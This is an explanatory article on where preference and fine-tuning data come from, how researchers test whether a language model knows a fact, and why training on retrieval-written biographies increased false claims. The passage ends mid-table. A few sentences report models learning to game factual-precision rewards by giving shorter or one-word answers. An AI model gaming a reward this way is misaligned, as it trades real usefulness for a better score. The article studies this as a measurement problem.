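# Choosing Preference Data Sources and the Risk of Teaching Unfamiliar Knowledge

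## How models are trained on example answers and on preferences

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then teach it to respond to requests using example answers or pairs of answers in which one is labeled as better. These answers can come from people, a stronger model, a model with a search engine, or the model being trained. The source affects what the finished model claims about the world and how often it hallucinates, which means stating a false factual claim as true.

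### From the base model to supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in documents. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. It has also absorbed errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want the model to learn that the belief is common, but not to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

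Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect prompts, attach a target answer to each, and train the model to reproduce the targets. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, and the SFT loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that product:

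$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose a target biography contains the words "was born in 1931". If the model already gives "born" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives the year a probability of 0.01, the year adds about 4.6, so the training update mainly raises the probability of the year. The formula doesn't account for whether 1931 is correct or whether the date appeared in the pretraining data.

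The datasets can be small. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how this kind of training affects factual accuracy. They built their baseline from Meta's Llama-2 70B base model and only 3,200 prompts with human-written answers.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, which is the practical reason for using preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The older way of using these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model on the human choices to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away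 from the model they started with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard assumption about choices, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then use a known result about the RLHF objective: the best possible model $\pi^*$ is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

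$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. That is fortunate, since computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big]$$

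$$d_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad d_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("loser"). The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, normally of the model produced by SFT. $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how far the log-probability of each answer has moved from its value under the reference model. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A larger value of the positive number $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down. Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

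DPO training usually begins with the policy identical to the reference model. Both $d_w$ and $d_l$ are then 0, and since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for every pair, regardless of who wrote the answers or how good they are. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, with $\beta = 0.1$ the input to the sigmoid is 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 15, because the loss depends only on the difference between $d_w$ and $d_l$.

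The reference model complicates the use of preference pairs collected by someone else. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the SFT model generated the answers in the dataset, and they use that model as the reference. When it is unavailable, they advise creating a reference by first training on the chosen answers, so DPO on someone else's pairs may begin with SFT on answers from the same dataset.

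### Who writes the answers and who ranks them

Human-written answers were the original source, but they are expensive to collect in quantity. Copying a stronger model is cheaper. Among the chat models of 2023, Alpaca learnt from the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT, and Vicuna from those of ChatGPT (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023, *FActScore*). Developers can also let the model look things up while it writes and then train on the result, or they can sample answers from the model they are about to train. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each prompt from the model to be trained and kept the most accurate as the SFT target.

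Ranking answers is a separate task from writing them, and descriptions of datasets easily blur the two. In the original DPO recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and people only choose between them, so a set of "human preferences" may contain no human-written answers. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts preference datasets by the source of the answers and by the method of labelling them. The table applies the same division to five kinds of pairs.

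| Pairs | Writer of the chosen answer | Writer of the rejected answer | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, standard recipe | The SFT model | The SFT model | People |
| Lin and colleagues, own biographies | The base model | The base model | An automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia |
| Lin and colleagues, retrieval pairs | The base model with looked-up passages | The base model alone | A fixed rule: the looked-up answer wins |
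| Huang and Goyal, mixed sources | Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B | The other of the two | A reward model, pair by pair |
| Huang and Goyal, fixed order | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | A fixed rule: the stronger model wins |

Even when answers are ranked one pair at a time, the ranking can depend on which model wrote them. When Huang and Goyal had a reward model choose between one answer from each of the two models, roughly 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma.

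A writer of example answers passes on much more information than a ranker. The loss is computed on every token the writer produces, including names and dates, while a ranker contributes one binary choice per pair. A fact-checker with access to all of Wikipedia may have much more information than the model, but if it only ranks the model's own answers, no sentence from Wikipedia becomes a training target. If the model instead writes example answers with the same Wikipedia pages in view, the contents of those pages become part of the targets.

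Researchers also classify answers as on-policy or off-policy, but they define these terms differently. In the common, looser sense, on-policy answers are sampled from the model in training or a recent copy of it, and off-policy answers come from people or another model. Chen and colleagues count self-generated answers as on-policy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. It classes the pairs in *FLAME* as off-policy, although the model wrote them, because the pairs stay fixed while training moves the model away from the version that produced them. The strict usage is defensible, but the looser one is more useful for considering which facts an answer contains, because it separates a model's own slightly outdated answers from those of people or other models.

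### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model relevant documents along with the prompt. A search component, the retriever, finds the passages in a collection of texts that best match the prompt, and the system places them in front of the prompt before the model answers. Lin and colleagues retrieved twenty Wikipedia passages for each person whose biography they wanted, re-ranked them with a second model and supplied the top ten. This process does not change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing from the passages once they are removed. However, an answer written with retrieval can become training data for a model that is not given the passages. Its training example then contains only the request, "Tell me a bio of" some person, and a target answer full of details copied from the passages.

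### Measuring factual accuracy with FActScore

To compare training sources, researchers need a measure of how much of a long answer is true. Min and colleagues proposed FActScore, which first splits an answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Each claim is then checked against a chosen source, and the answer's score is the share of claims that the source supports. If a biography contains ten claims and Wikipedia supports six, it scores 60%. A model's FActScore is the average over its answers.

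A correct claim that the source omits counts as unsupported and lowers the model's score. All claims have equal weight, so a birthplace counts as much as a Nobel Prize. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic estimators. For each system, the best estimator came within two points of the score from human checking, though individual verdicts were less reliable than the averages.

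The more serious weakness is that the score measures precision and ignores how much the answer covers. If the ten-claim biography is cut after its first five claims, and four of those are right, the score rises from 60 to 80 even though the reader loses two true claims. The example is realistic, because in all three systems that Min and colleagues checked by hand, claims late in an answer were significantly less accurate than early ones. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for factual precision learnt to write much shorter and less detailed answers, since an answer with one correct claim and no others gets the same reward as an answer with fifty correct claims.

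However, making answers shorter does not by itself make them more accurate. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) includes an experiment in which the shortest answer was always the chosen one. The resulting model made very few claims but still did poorly on FActScore. Shortening an answer improves its accuracy only if the claims removed are less accurate than the rest.

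The average score also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, so refusing hard prompts does not lower it. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the biography prompts and scored 58.3, while InstructGPT answered 99.5% and scored 42.5. If each refusal counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0 and 42.3, cutting ChatGPT's lead by about half.

Versions of the measure differ on both points. Lin and colleagues describe a penalty in the original score for answers with fewer than ten claims, but they leave it out of their own results because a separate test of helpfulness covers detail. Such conventions can change the score substantially. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, a later measure of the same family, and found that one method had trained its model to give answers of about one word, most of them without any checkable claim. The model's precision on one set of prompts was 0.101 when answers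 without a checkable claim were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. A percentage alone is therefore hard to interpret, and Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside it.

Their tests also covered PerplexityAI, a commercial system that uses a search engine to answer questions. It scored 71.5, about 13 points above ChatGPT, while refusing less often and making more claims per answer. The two systems differ in more than search, so the gap does not isolate the effect of retrieval. PerplexityAI also still made mistakes, some of them by copying search results that had little to do with the person. But looking things up plausibly improves answers, which suggests having a system with access to documents write the training answers, then training a model without that access to reproduce them. Lin and colleagues began from the same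 premise, that training answers should be more factual than what the model writes unaided. The question is whether training on answers from a better-informed source makes the model itself better informed.

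## What it means for a model to know a fact, and how this is tested

How a training answer affects a model depends partly on how much of that answer the model could already have produced. A claim in the answer is unfamiliar if the model cannot reliably produce it from its own parameters. Nobody can look a claim up in the parameters, so in practice this definition depends on how the model is tested. "Reliably" might mean every time or one time in a hundred, and "produce" might mean answering a question or finishing a half-written sentence. Researchers have made different choices on these points, so the same claim can be familiar under one test and unfamiliar under another.

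### SLiCK: asking the same question many times

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman et al. (2024) built a test called SLiCK for questions with one short answer, such as "Where is Paris located?" They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. A base model may not answer a question given on its own, so they put four examples of the same kind, with answers, before each question. The choice of examples affects the model's answer, so they repeated this with ten random sets of examples.

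For each set, they recorded one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some randomness. Each question therefore received 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones, and they assigned its category based on the pattern of correct answers.

| Category | Rule | Share of the dataset | Example question and correct answer |
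|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
| Unknown | No answer of either kind is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

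Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as Known, so one correct answer in 170 is enough. They reason that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. The categories did predict later performance. After fine-tuning on five different selections of questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of new Unknown questions correctly, compared with 6.5% to 17.2% of WeaklyKnown ones. When the test used fewer than ten sets of examples, accuracy on the questions classified as Unknown was higher, which suggests that a shorter test misses facts the model knows.

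A different test, P(True), shows the model the correct answer and measures the probability it assigns to that answer being true. Gekhman and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of P(True) and SLiCK in cases where both classed a similar share of questions as unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered many more of the questions classed as unknown by P(True) than of those classed as unknown by SLiCK. SLiCK measures whether a model can produce an answer, which is evidently a different ability from recognising one.

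If a question is vague, a model may never give the expected answer, even if it knows the fact and gets 170 attempts. For example, "Where is Benedict located?" doesn't specify which Benedict, so a model that knows about the one in Hubbard County could keep answering about another.

### Claim-conditioned probability

A training answer several paragraphs long doesn't come with short questions to test the model on. UNIT, the method that Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) present in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's words to mark doubtful claims. It scores the claims with claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) designed in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* to find errors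 in a model's own output.

The raw probability a model gives a word is a poor measure of whether it knows a fact. Suppose a biography states that someone studied painting. The model may give "painting" a low probability because it could also have mentioned the year of graduation or written "art" instead. These alternatives have no bearing on whether the model knows what the person studied. The score is meant to isolate the uncertainty that does, such as when probability is split between "painting", "acting" and "sculpture".

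At each word, the procedure lists the model's most probable alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A separate classifier then judges whether the altered text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. Entailing alternatives count as the same meaning and contradicting ones as rivals, while the rest drop out. The score for a word is the share of the remaining probability that goes to the original meaning:

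$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_j} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in S_j \cup R_j} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}, \qquad u(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} \text{CCP}(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the word at position $j$, $x_{<j}$ is the text before it, $x_j^k$ are the alternatives, $S_j$ are those with the same meaning, $R_j$ are the rivals, and $C$ is the set of positions of the claim's words. Function words such as "the" get a ratio of 1. The claim score $u(C)$ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more uncertainty. Because the formula multiplies the ratios, a claim with many informative words tends to score as more uncertain than one with few.

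When the score is applied to text the model didn't write, a human writer may have chosen a word that isn't among the model's listed alternatives. If those alternatives all contradict that word, the ratio is 0 and the claim gets the maximum uncertainty of 1.

Wu and colleagues then label the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as uncertain and the rest as certain. This fixes the share of unfamiliar claims at 25%, even for a model with far more knowledge. The labels therefore compare claims within one dataset but don't measure how much of that dataset a model knows.

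The score is also only weakly related to truth. In the fine-tuned models' answers, the best cut-off separated true claims from false ones with a balanced accuracy of about 62%, where guessing gives 50%. This is a serious weakness for checking facts, but it matters less for testing familiarity, since a model can be confident and wrong.

### The consistent-recall test

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, object that claim-conditioned probability is sensitive to a claim's phrasing and position. They went back to asking questions, but asked about individual claims in long answers. They used 3,467 prompts with crowd-written answers from the OpenAssistant collection. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, split the answers into claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. This left 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims, 62% of the total.

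For each of these claims, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that make sense without the original answer. The model under test, the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base, answers every question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$. The claim counts as known if

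$$|\{j : e_j \geq 1\}| \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad |\{j : d_j \geq 1\}| \leq 2$$

At least two questions must get a supporting answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. A question with one answer of each kind counts towards both totals. The minimum is two because a single question may be worded so closely to the claim that it gives the answer away. Up to two contradicted questions are allowed because some questions are vague and have several correct answers.

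By this rule, 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base. That figure depends heavily on the thresholds. It fell to 53.6% when Becker and colleagues required three questions with both answers supporting the claim, and rose to 84.7% when they dropped the limit on contradictions. Since the model and claims stayed the same, 79.4% is best read as the result of one reasonable rule.

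Individual verdicts can also be wrong. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the model named another city in response to three questions, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions were different. Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 19.2% received no contradicting answers. In those cases, the model may have answered a slightly different question.

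### One sentence under three tests

Suppose a training biography includes the sentence "Ada Morland was a botanist who was born in 1931 and taught in Leeds." The person and all the results below are invented. To apply SLiCK, a researcher would first turn the three claims into questions, such as "In what year was Ada Morland born?"

For claim-conditioned probability, suppose the model gives "botanist" a probability of 0.54, the synonym "phytologist" 0.02 and the rival "painter" 0.14. The remaining 0.30 goes to words such as "remarkable", which are left out of the calculation. Dividing the probability of "botanist" and its synonym by the total for all three words gives 0.56/0.70, or 0.80. If the other words in the claim have a ratio of 1, the uncertainty is 0.20. For the birth year, "1931" has a probability of 0.03 and rival years have 0.57, so the uncertainty is 0.95. For the city, an earlier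 sentence in the biography places Morland in Leeds, so rival cities get little probability and the uncertainty is 0.10. Suppose also that the most uncertain quarter of the dataset starts at an uncertainty of 0.70.

| Claim | SLiCK | Claim-conditioned probability | Consistent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a botanist | 10 of 10 greedy answers correct: HighlyKnown | 0.20: certain | 5 questions supported, 0 contradicted: known |
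| Taught in Leeds | 3 of 10 greedy answers correct: MaybeKnown | 0.10: certain | 2 supported, 4 contradicted: unknown |
| Was born in 1931 | 0 of 10 greedy and 8 of 160 sampled answers correct: WeaklyKnown | 0.95: uncertain | 1 supported, 5 contradicted: unknown |

All three tests give the same result for the occupation. The birth year counts as Known only under SLiCK, because its threshold is lenient. Leeds fails only the consistent-recall test, which doesn't show the model the earlier sentence and allows few wrong answers. A researcher removing unfamiliar claims from this sentence would therefore delete none, one or two, depending on the test.

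### Why a model's own answer is an imperfect test

Developers can also train a model on its own answers instead of testing individual claims. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues used answers sampled from the base model as training targets. Becker and colleagues point out that this treats every claim in a self-generated answer as known. It is a test with one trial, and it can count a guess as knowledge or miss a fact the model knows. If the model spreads its probability over thirty birth years at about 3% each, it will still write one of them, and that year will be classed as known. The answer may also leave out Morland's occupation even though the model would have given it correctly every time.

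Repeated sampling exposes guesses, but not false beliefs, meaning wrong answers that a model gives consistently. One OpenAssistant answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked about this in five ways, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 27% all ten times, which is actually dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The true claim failed the consistent-recall test, and the false claim that dark matter is 27% of all matter would have passed, because the test compares the model's answers only with the claim, not with an outside source. An explanation of dark matter generated by the model could well include the same error.

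SLiCK compares the model's answers with the correct one, so it can't class a false belief as known. It would put the 85% figure under Unknown, along with facts for which the model guesses differently each time. A yes-or-no label for familiarity therefore has to be separate from a label for truth. A claim labeled "known" isn't necessarily safe to train on. When a true claim is labeled "unknown", the model may have no answer or may firmly hold a wrong one.

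### Where a yes-or-no label breaks down

If a model produces a fact once in twenty tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that 160 samples contain no correct answer is $0.95^{160}$, or about 0.03%, so SLiCK will almost certainly class the fact as Known. The consistent-recall test uses ten answers, and the chance of getting support on two questions is only about 8%. If all the other tries give wrong answers, the test's limit on contradictions removes even that chance.

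SLiCK may not be right here. The greedy answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor, and a model that keeps guessing common occupations will eventually reach "journalist". The rate of correct answers, compared with the rate expected from guessing, is more informative than either label. Any yes-or-no label needs a cut-off, which should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

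A different problem arises when the model recalls a fact under only one wording. SLiCK varies the solved examples but keeps the question fixed, so the result depends on whether the question uses that wording. Claim-conditioned probability covers only the wording of the training answer. The consistent-recall test would normally reject the fact because it requires support on two different questions.

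Facts that a model can recall only under some wordings may be uncommon. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with questions close to Wikipedia's wording and with natural rephrasings. They found no significant difference between the two in 104 statistical comparisons. The comparisons were of overall distributions, so recall of individual facts could still depend on wording.

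The direction of the question mattered more. If a source names Oasis first and then the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig, the direct question asks for the club and the reverse question asks for the band. All the models except Gemini-2.5-Flash had lower recall rates on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Whether a fact is labeled familiar can therefore depend on how the question is asked. The prompt for a biography supplies the name, so failure on the reverse question is a poor reason to call the claim unfamiliar.

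A single label of "known" or "unknown" is hardest to apply to a fact that a model has stored but can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues tested for storage by giving the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were correct in either format. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions without the passage, two in each direction.

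Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts and found that the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of them. Yet these models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Some of the facts counted as stored could have been educated guesses, since the passage in the storage test narrows down the answer. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and by switching off reasoning in that test.

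They also found that reasoning let models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This is good evidence that the two groups of facts differ, although reasoning could also help a model infer an answer from related facts.

The meaning of "unknown" depends on the model's size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion had failed to store 23%. An "unknown" fact is therefore more often absent from a small model, while a large model may well have stored it but failed to recall it for that question.

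This also helps explain the split over Leeds. Claim-conditioned probability uses the preceding text, much as the storage test does, while a separate question requires the model to retrieve the fact unaided. A stored fact that the model can't retrieve still counts as unfamiliar, because the model can't reliably produce it. But training on it may make existing knowledge easier to retrieve, whereas an absent fact has to be learnt from the training answer. An "unknown" label covers both cases, which makes any experiment that trains on such facts harder to interpret, including Gekhman and colleagues' finding that learning them makes a model lose correct answers it used to give.

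## A study in which retrieval-written answers increased false claims

Lin and colleagues encountered the problem of unfamiliar facts in a 2024 pilot study for *FLAME*. They used retrieval to produce training answers that would teach a model to write more accurate biographies, but the models trained on those answers made more false claims than before. Biographies suited the study because accuracy is almost all that matters in them, and because Wikipedia covers public figures well enough to check most claims.

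### How the pilot worked

Lin and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, the smallest base model in Meta's Llama-2 family. They chose 500 people as biography subjects for training and another 183 for testing, varying in nationality, profession and fame. Llama-2-Chat 70B, a larger model that Meta had trained for conversation, wrote biographies of five of the 500. With these five in the prompt as examples, Llama-2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of the remaining 495 people. For the retrieval-written answers, the same model wrote ten more per person with Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

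Lin and colleagues trained one model with SFT on each set of biographies. For DPO on the model's own answers, they computed the FActScore of all 4,950 biographies and compared the ten about each person in all 45 possible pairs. They used the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the chosen answer and discarded ties. For DPO with retrieval, they did no scoring and always chose the retrieval-written biography over the model's own.

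All four trained models then wrote biographies of the 183 new people without any passages. The table shows their average results alongside the base model's. A claim counts as "false" here if the automatic checker found no support for it in Wikipedia.

| Model | Chosen or target answers | Rejected answers | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
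| Base model with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Own | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Retrieval-written | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Own, higher FActScore | Own, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-written | Own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

### Reading the scores and the counts

Retrieval raised the base model's score by 16.3 points, so the retrieval-written answers were better. But SFT on them led to a score 2.2 points lower than SFT on the model's own answers, and with DPO the gap was 18.1 points.

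These gaps came mainly from extra false claims. The two SFT models made almost the same number of correct claims per biography, but the one trained on retrieval-written answers made 1.9 more false ones. DPO with retrieval had a much larger effect of the same kind. That model made 47.6 claims per biography, while the others made between 34 and 38. Compared with the SFT model trained on retrieval-written answers, it made 11.2 more false claims and 0.8 fewer correct ones, which left it with almost three times as many false claims as correct ones.

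Longer answers tend to be less accurate anyway, because later claims are more often wrong. But the model may not have learnt this length from its chosen answers. For people in the test set, the base model made slightly fewer claims with retrieval than without it. If the same was true for people in the training set, the chosen biographies had fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the DPO-trained model made far more claims than either.

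The SFT gap of 2.2 points is small enough to be noise. Lin and colleagues give one figure per condition, with no error bars and no repeated training runs. On the conference's checklist, they marked the question about statistical significance as not applicable, saying they had followed the established practice of comparing average FActScores. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error over 183 people is then $20/\sqrt{183}$, or about 1.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.9 points either way, which is more than the SFT gap. The 20 is an assumption, but it would have to be implausibly large for noise to explain the DPO gap of 18.1.

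### The argument from unfamiliar facts

Lin and colleagues offer their explanation cautiously, as what "likely" happened. Set out in steps, with the part about new people made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Retrieval-written biographies contain facts that the model can't reliably produce by itself.
2. Training on them teaches the model to make claims of that sort about people in general.
3. Training on them doesn't teach the model the corresponding facts about people outside the training set.
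4. So when the model writes about someone new, it makes the claims anyway and invents their content.

A model trained on hundreds of biographies with exact birth years, schools and prizes will tend to supply the same details for Ada Morland, the invented botanist, whether or not it has any information about them.

The model almost certainly gained no knowledge about new people. None of the 183 test subjects were in the training set, so even memorising every training biography would have helped it little. But Lin and colleagues didn't test the models on the people in the training set, where a model that had absorbed the retrieved facts might have done better. The pilot therefore shows that retrieval-written answers made the model worse at writing about people it hadn't been trained on, but doesn't show whether those answers taught it anything about the people they described.

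The training answers plausibly contained unfamiliar facts, but Lin and colleagues didn't test individual claims for familiarity. The best indirect evidence is that the base model's average number of correct claims per biography rose from 14.4 to 18.6 when it could see the passages. On average, then, at least 4.2 correct claims per biography were ones it hadn't produced without help. The number could be much higher if the passages also replaced claims the model would have got right by itself. Some of the new claims may also have been facts the model had stored but couldn't retrieve unaided.

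The retrieval-written answers also contained many errors, averaging 15.9 false claims on the test people, 46% of the total. The prompts may have contributed, because each example biography came with a single passage, while the model had ten when it wrote about a new person. If the examples contained details missing from their passages, they showed the model that it didn't have to keep to its sources. The false claims can't explain why retrieval did worse, since the model's own answers contained even more of them, but they make the pilot a poor test of the effect of training on *accurate* unfamiliar facts.

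The more serious doubt is that the model may have learnt to imitate the style of the retrieval-written answers. A writer with encyclopedia pages in view may use more dates and titles, and may borrow the encyclopedia's phrasing and order. A model that learns to write like this will need details it doesn't have, even if every fact in its training answers was familiar. Lin and colleagues' account predicts that training on dense, encyclopedic biographies made up only of familiar facts would be harmless, but if the style did the damage, it would be as harmful as training on the retrieval-written answers. The pilot has no condition that distinguishes these explanations.

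The last step, in which the model invents claims, fits the counts well. DPO with retrieval averaged 12.9 more false claims than the base model and only 1.7 fewer correct ones. If the main damage had been forgetting, correct claims should have fallen sharply. These averages could still hide some forgetting, because a model that makes more claims has more chances to get one right.

### Differences between the two DPO runs

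The DPO results are the most striking in the pilot and the hardest to interpret. When Lin and colleagues ranked the model's own answers by FActScore, the chosen biography had the higher FActScore in every pair. In the retrieval pairs, they always chose the retrieval-written biography, which was probably the less accurate one in some pairs. The 18.1-point gap therefore reflects a change in the ranking rule as well as the writer. Ranking by FActScore also meant training the model on the measure used to test it, although the test covered different people.

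Under the fixed rule, any habit of wording or layout that distinguishes retrieval-written answers also separates chosen from rejected answers throughout the dataset, so DPO can learn style as a shortcut. When one model writes both answers from the same kind of prompt, most such differences cancel out over many pairs.

The two runs may also have started from different models. Lin and colleagues don't specify the starting checkpoint for either run, but they compare each DPO model with the SFT model from the same source, which suggests that DPO started from that SFT model. If so, the runs had different reference models, and the 2.2-point gap between the SFT models existed before DPO began.

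It is also unclear how they paired retrieval-written biographies with the model's own. Matching the ten of each kind one to one would give 4,950 pairs, while matching each with all ten of the other kind would give 49,500. The appendix lists 500 DPO steps of 64 pairs each, but the rest of that description concerns the later 70B models. If the pilot used the same settings, it trained on 32,000 pairs, which is more than six passes over the smaller set but less than one over the larger. Training on only the model's own answers, with at most 22,275 pairs, would take about one and a half passes. Repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise details, so the number of passes could matter quite a lot.

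### Whether the model's own answers are the remedy

Lin and colleagues concluded that training on the model's own answers appeared to be crucial for accuracy with both SFT and DPO, but their pilot supports a weaker conclusion. SFT on the model's own answers slightly lowered the base model's score, from 39.1 to 37.9. The only trained model that beat the base model was trained on its own answers ranked by FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. Using the model's own answers may have avoided the harm that came with retrieval-written answers, but improving on the base model required outside information about which answers were right. In Lin and colleagues' later SFT runs on a 70B model, the model's own answers did better than human ones, but Becker and colleagues found no such benefit when they retested the method on a small model in 2026.

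Training on the model's own answers can also do harm that the pilot could not detect. Without a filter, these answers contain many errors (22 false claims per biography for the test people), and SFT raises the probability of every error in the training answers. The pilot tested the model on 183 people who were not in the training data, so it would have missed any memorised errors about the people who were.

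In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) looked for this kind of memorisation in reinforcement learning. In the method they studied, a model reasons its way to an answer several times, and training favours the attempts with correct final answers, along with any false claims they contain. They extracted false claims from successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the claim as one of four options. They tracked how often the model picked it as training went on.

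Across six open models and two datasets, the models picked these claims an average of 4.83 percentage points more often after making them during training. The rise was 0.17 points for false claims that the models had made about questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the claim later in its reasoning made almost no difference. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a model that chooses a false option on a test wouldn't necessarily volunteer it in free text. Still, their result is good evidence that a model can learn errors from its own output, and it makes filtering more important than the pilot's conclusion suggests.

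### Controls that would separate the explanations

To find out what caused the damage, an experimenter would have to vary familiarity, style and the ranking rule one at a time. The table lists four ways to do so. Every DPO run should also start from the same checkpoint and use the same number of pairs.

| Control | What it holds fixed | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers that differ only in their share of familiar claims | Prompts, style and number of claims | More errors with fewer familiar claims would support Lin and colleagues' account |
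| DPO with retrieval-written answers on both sides, ranked by FActScore | The ranking rule of the own-answer run | A gain in accuracy would put the blame on the fixed rule or on the contrast between writers |
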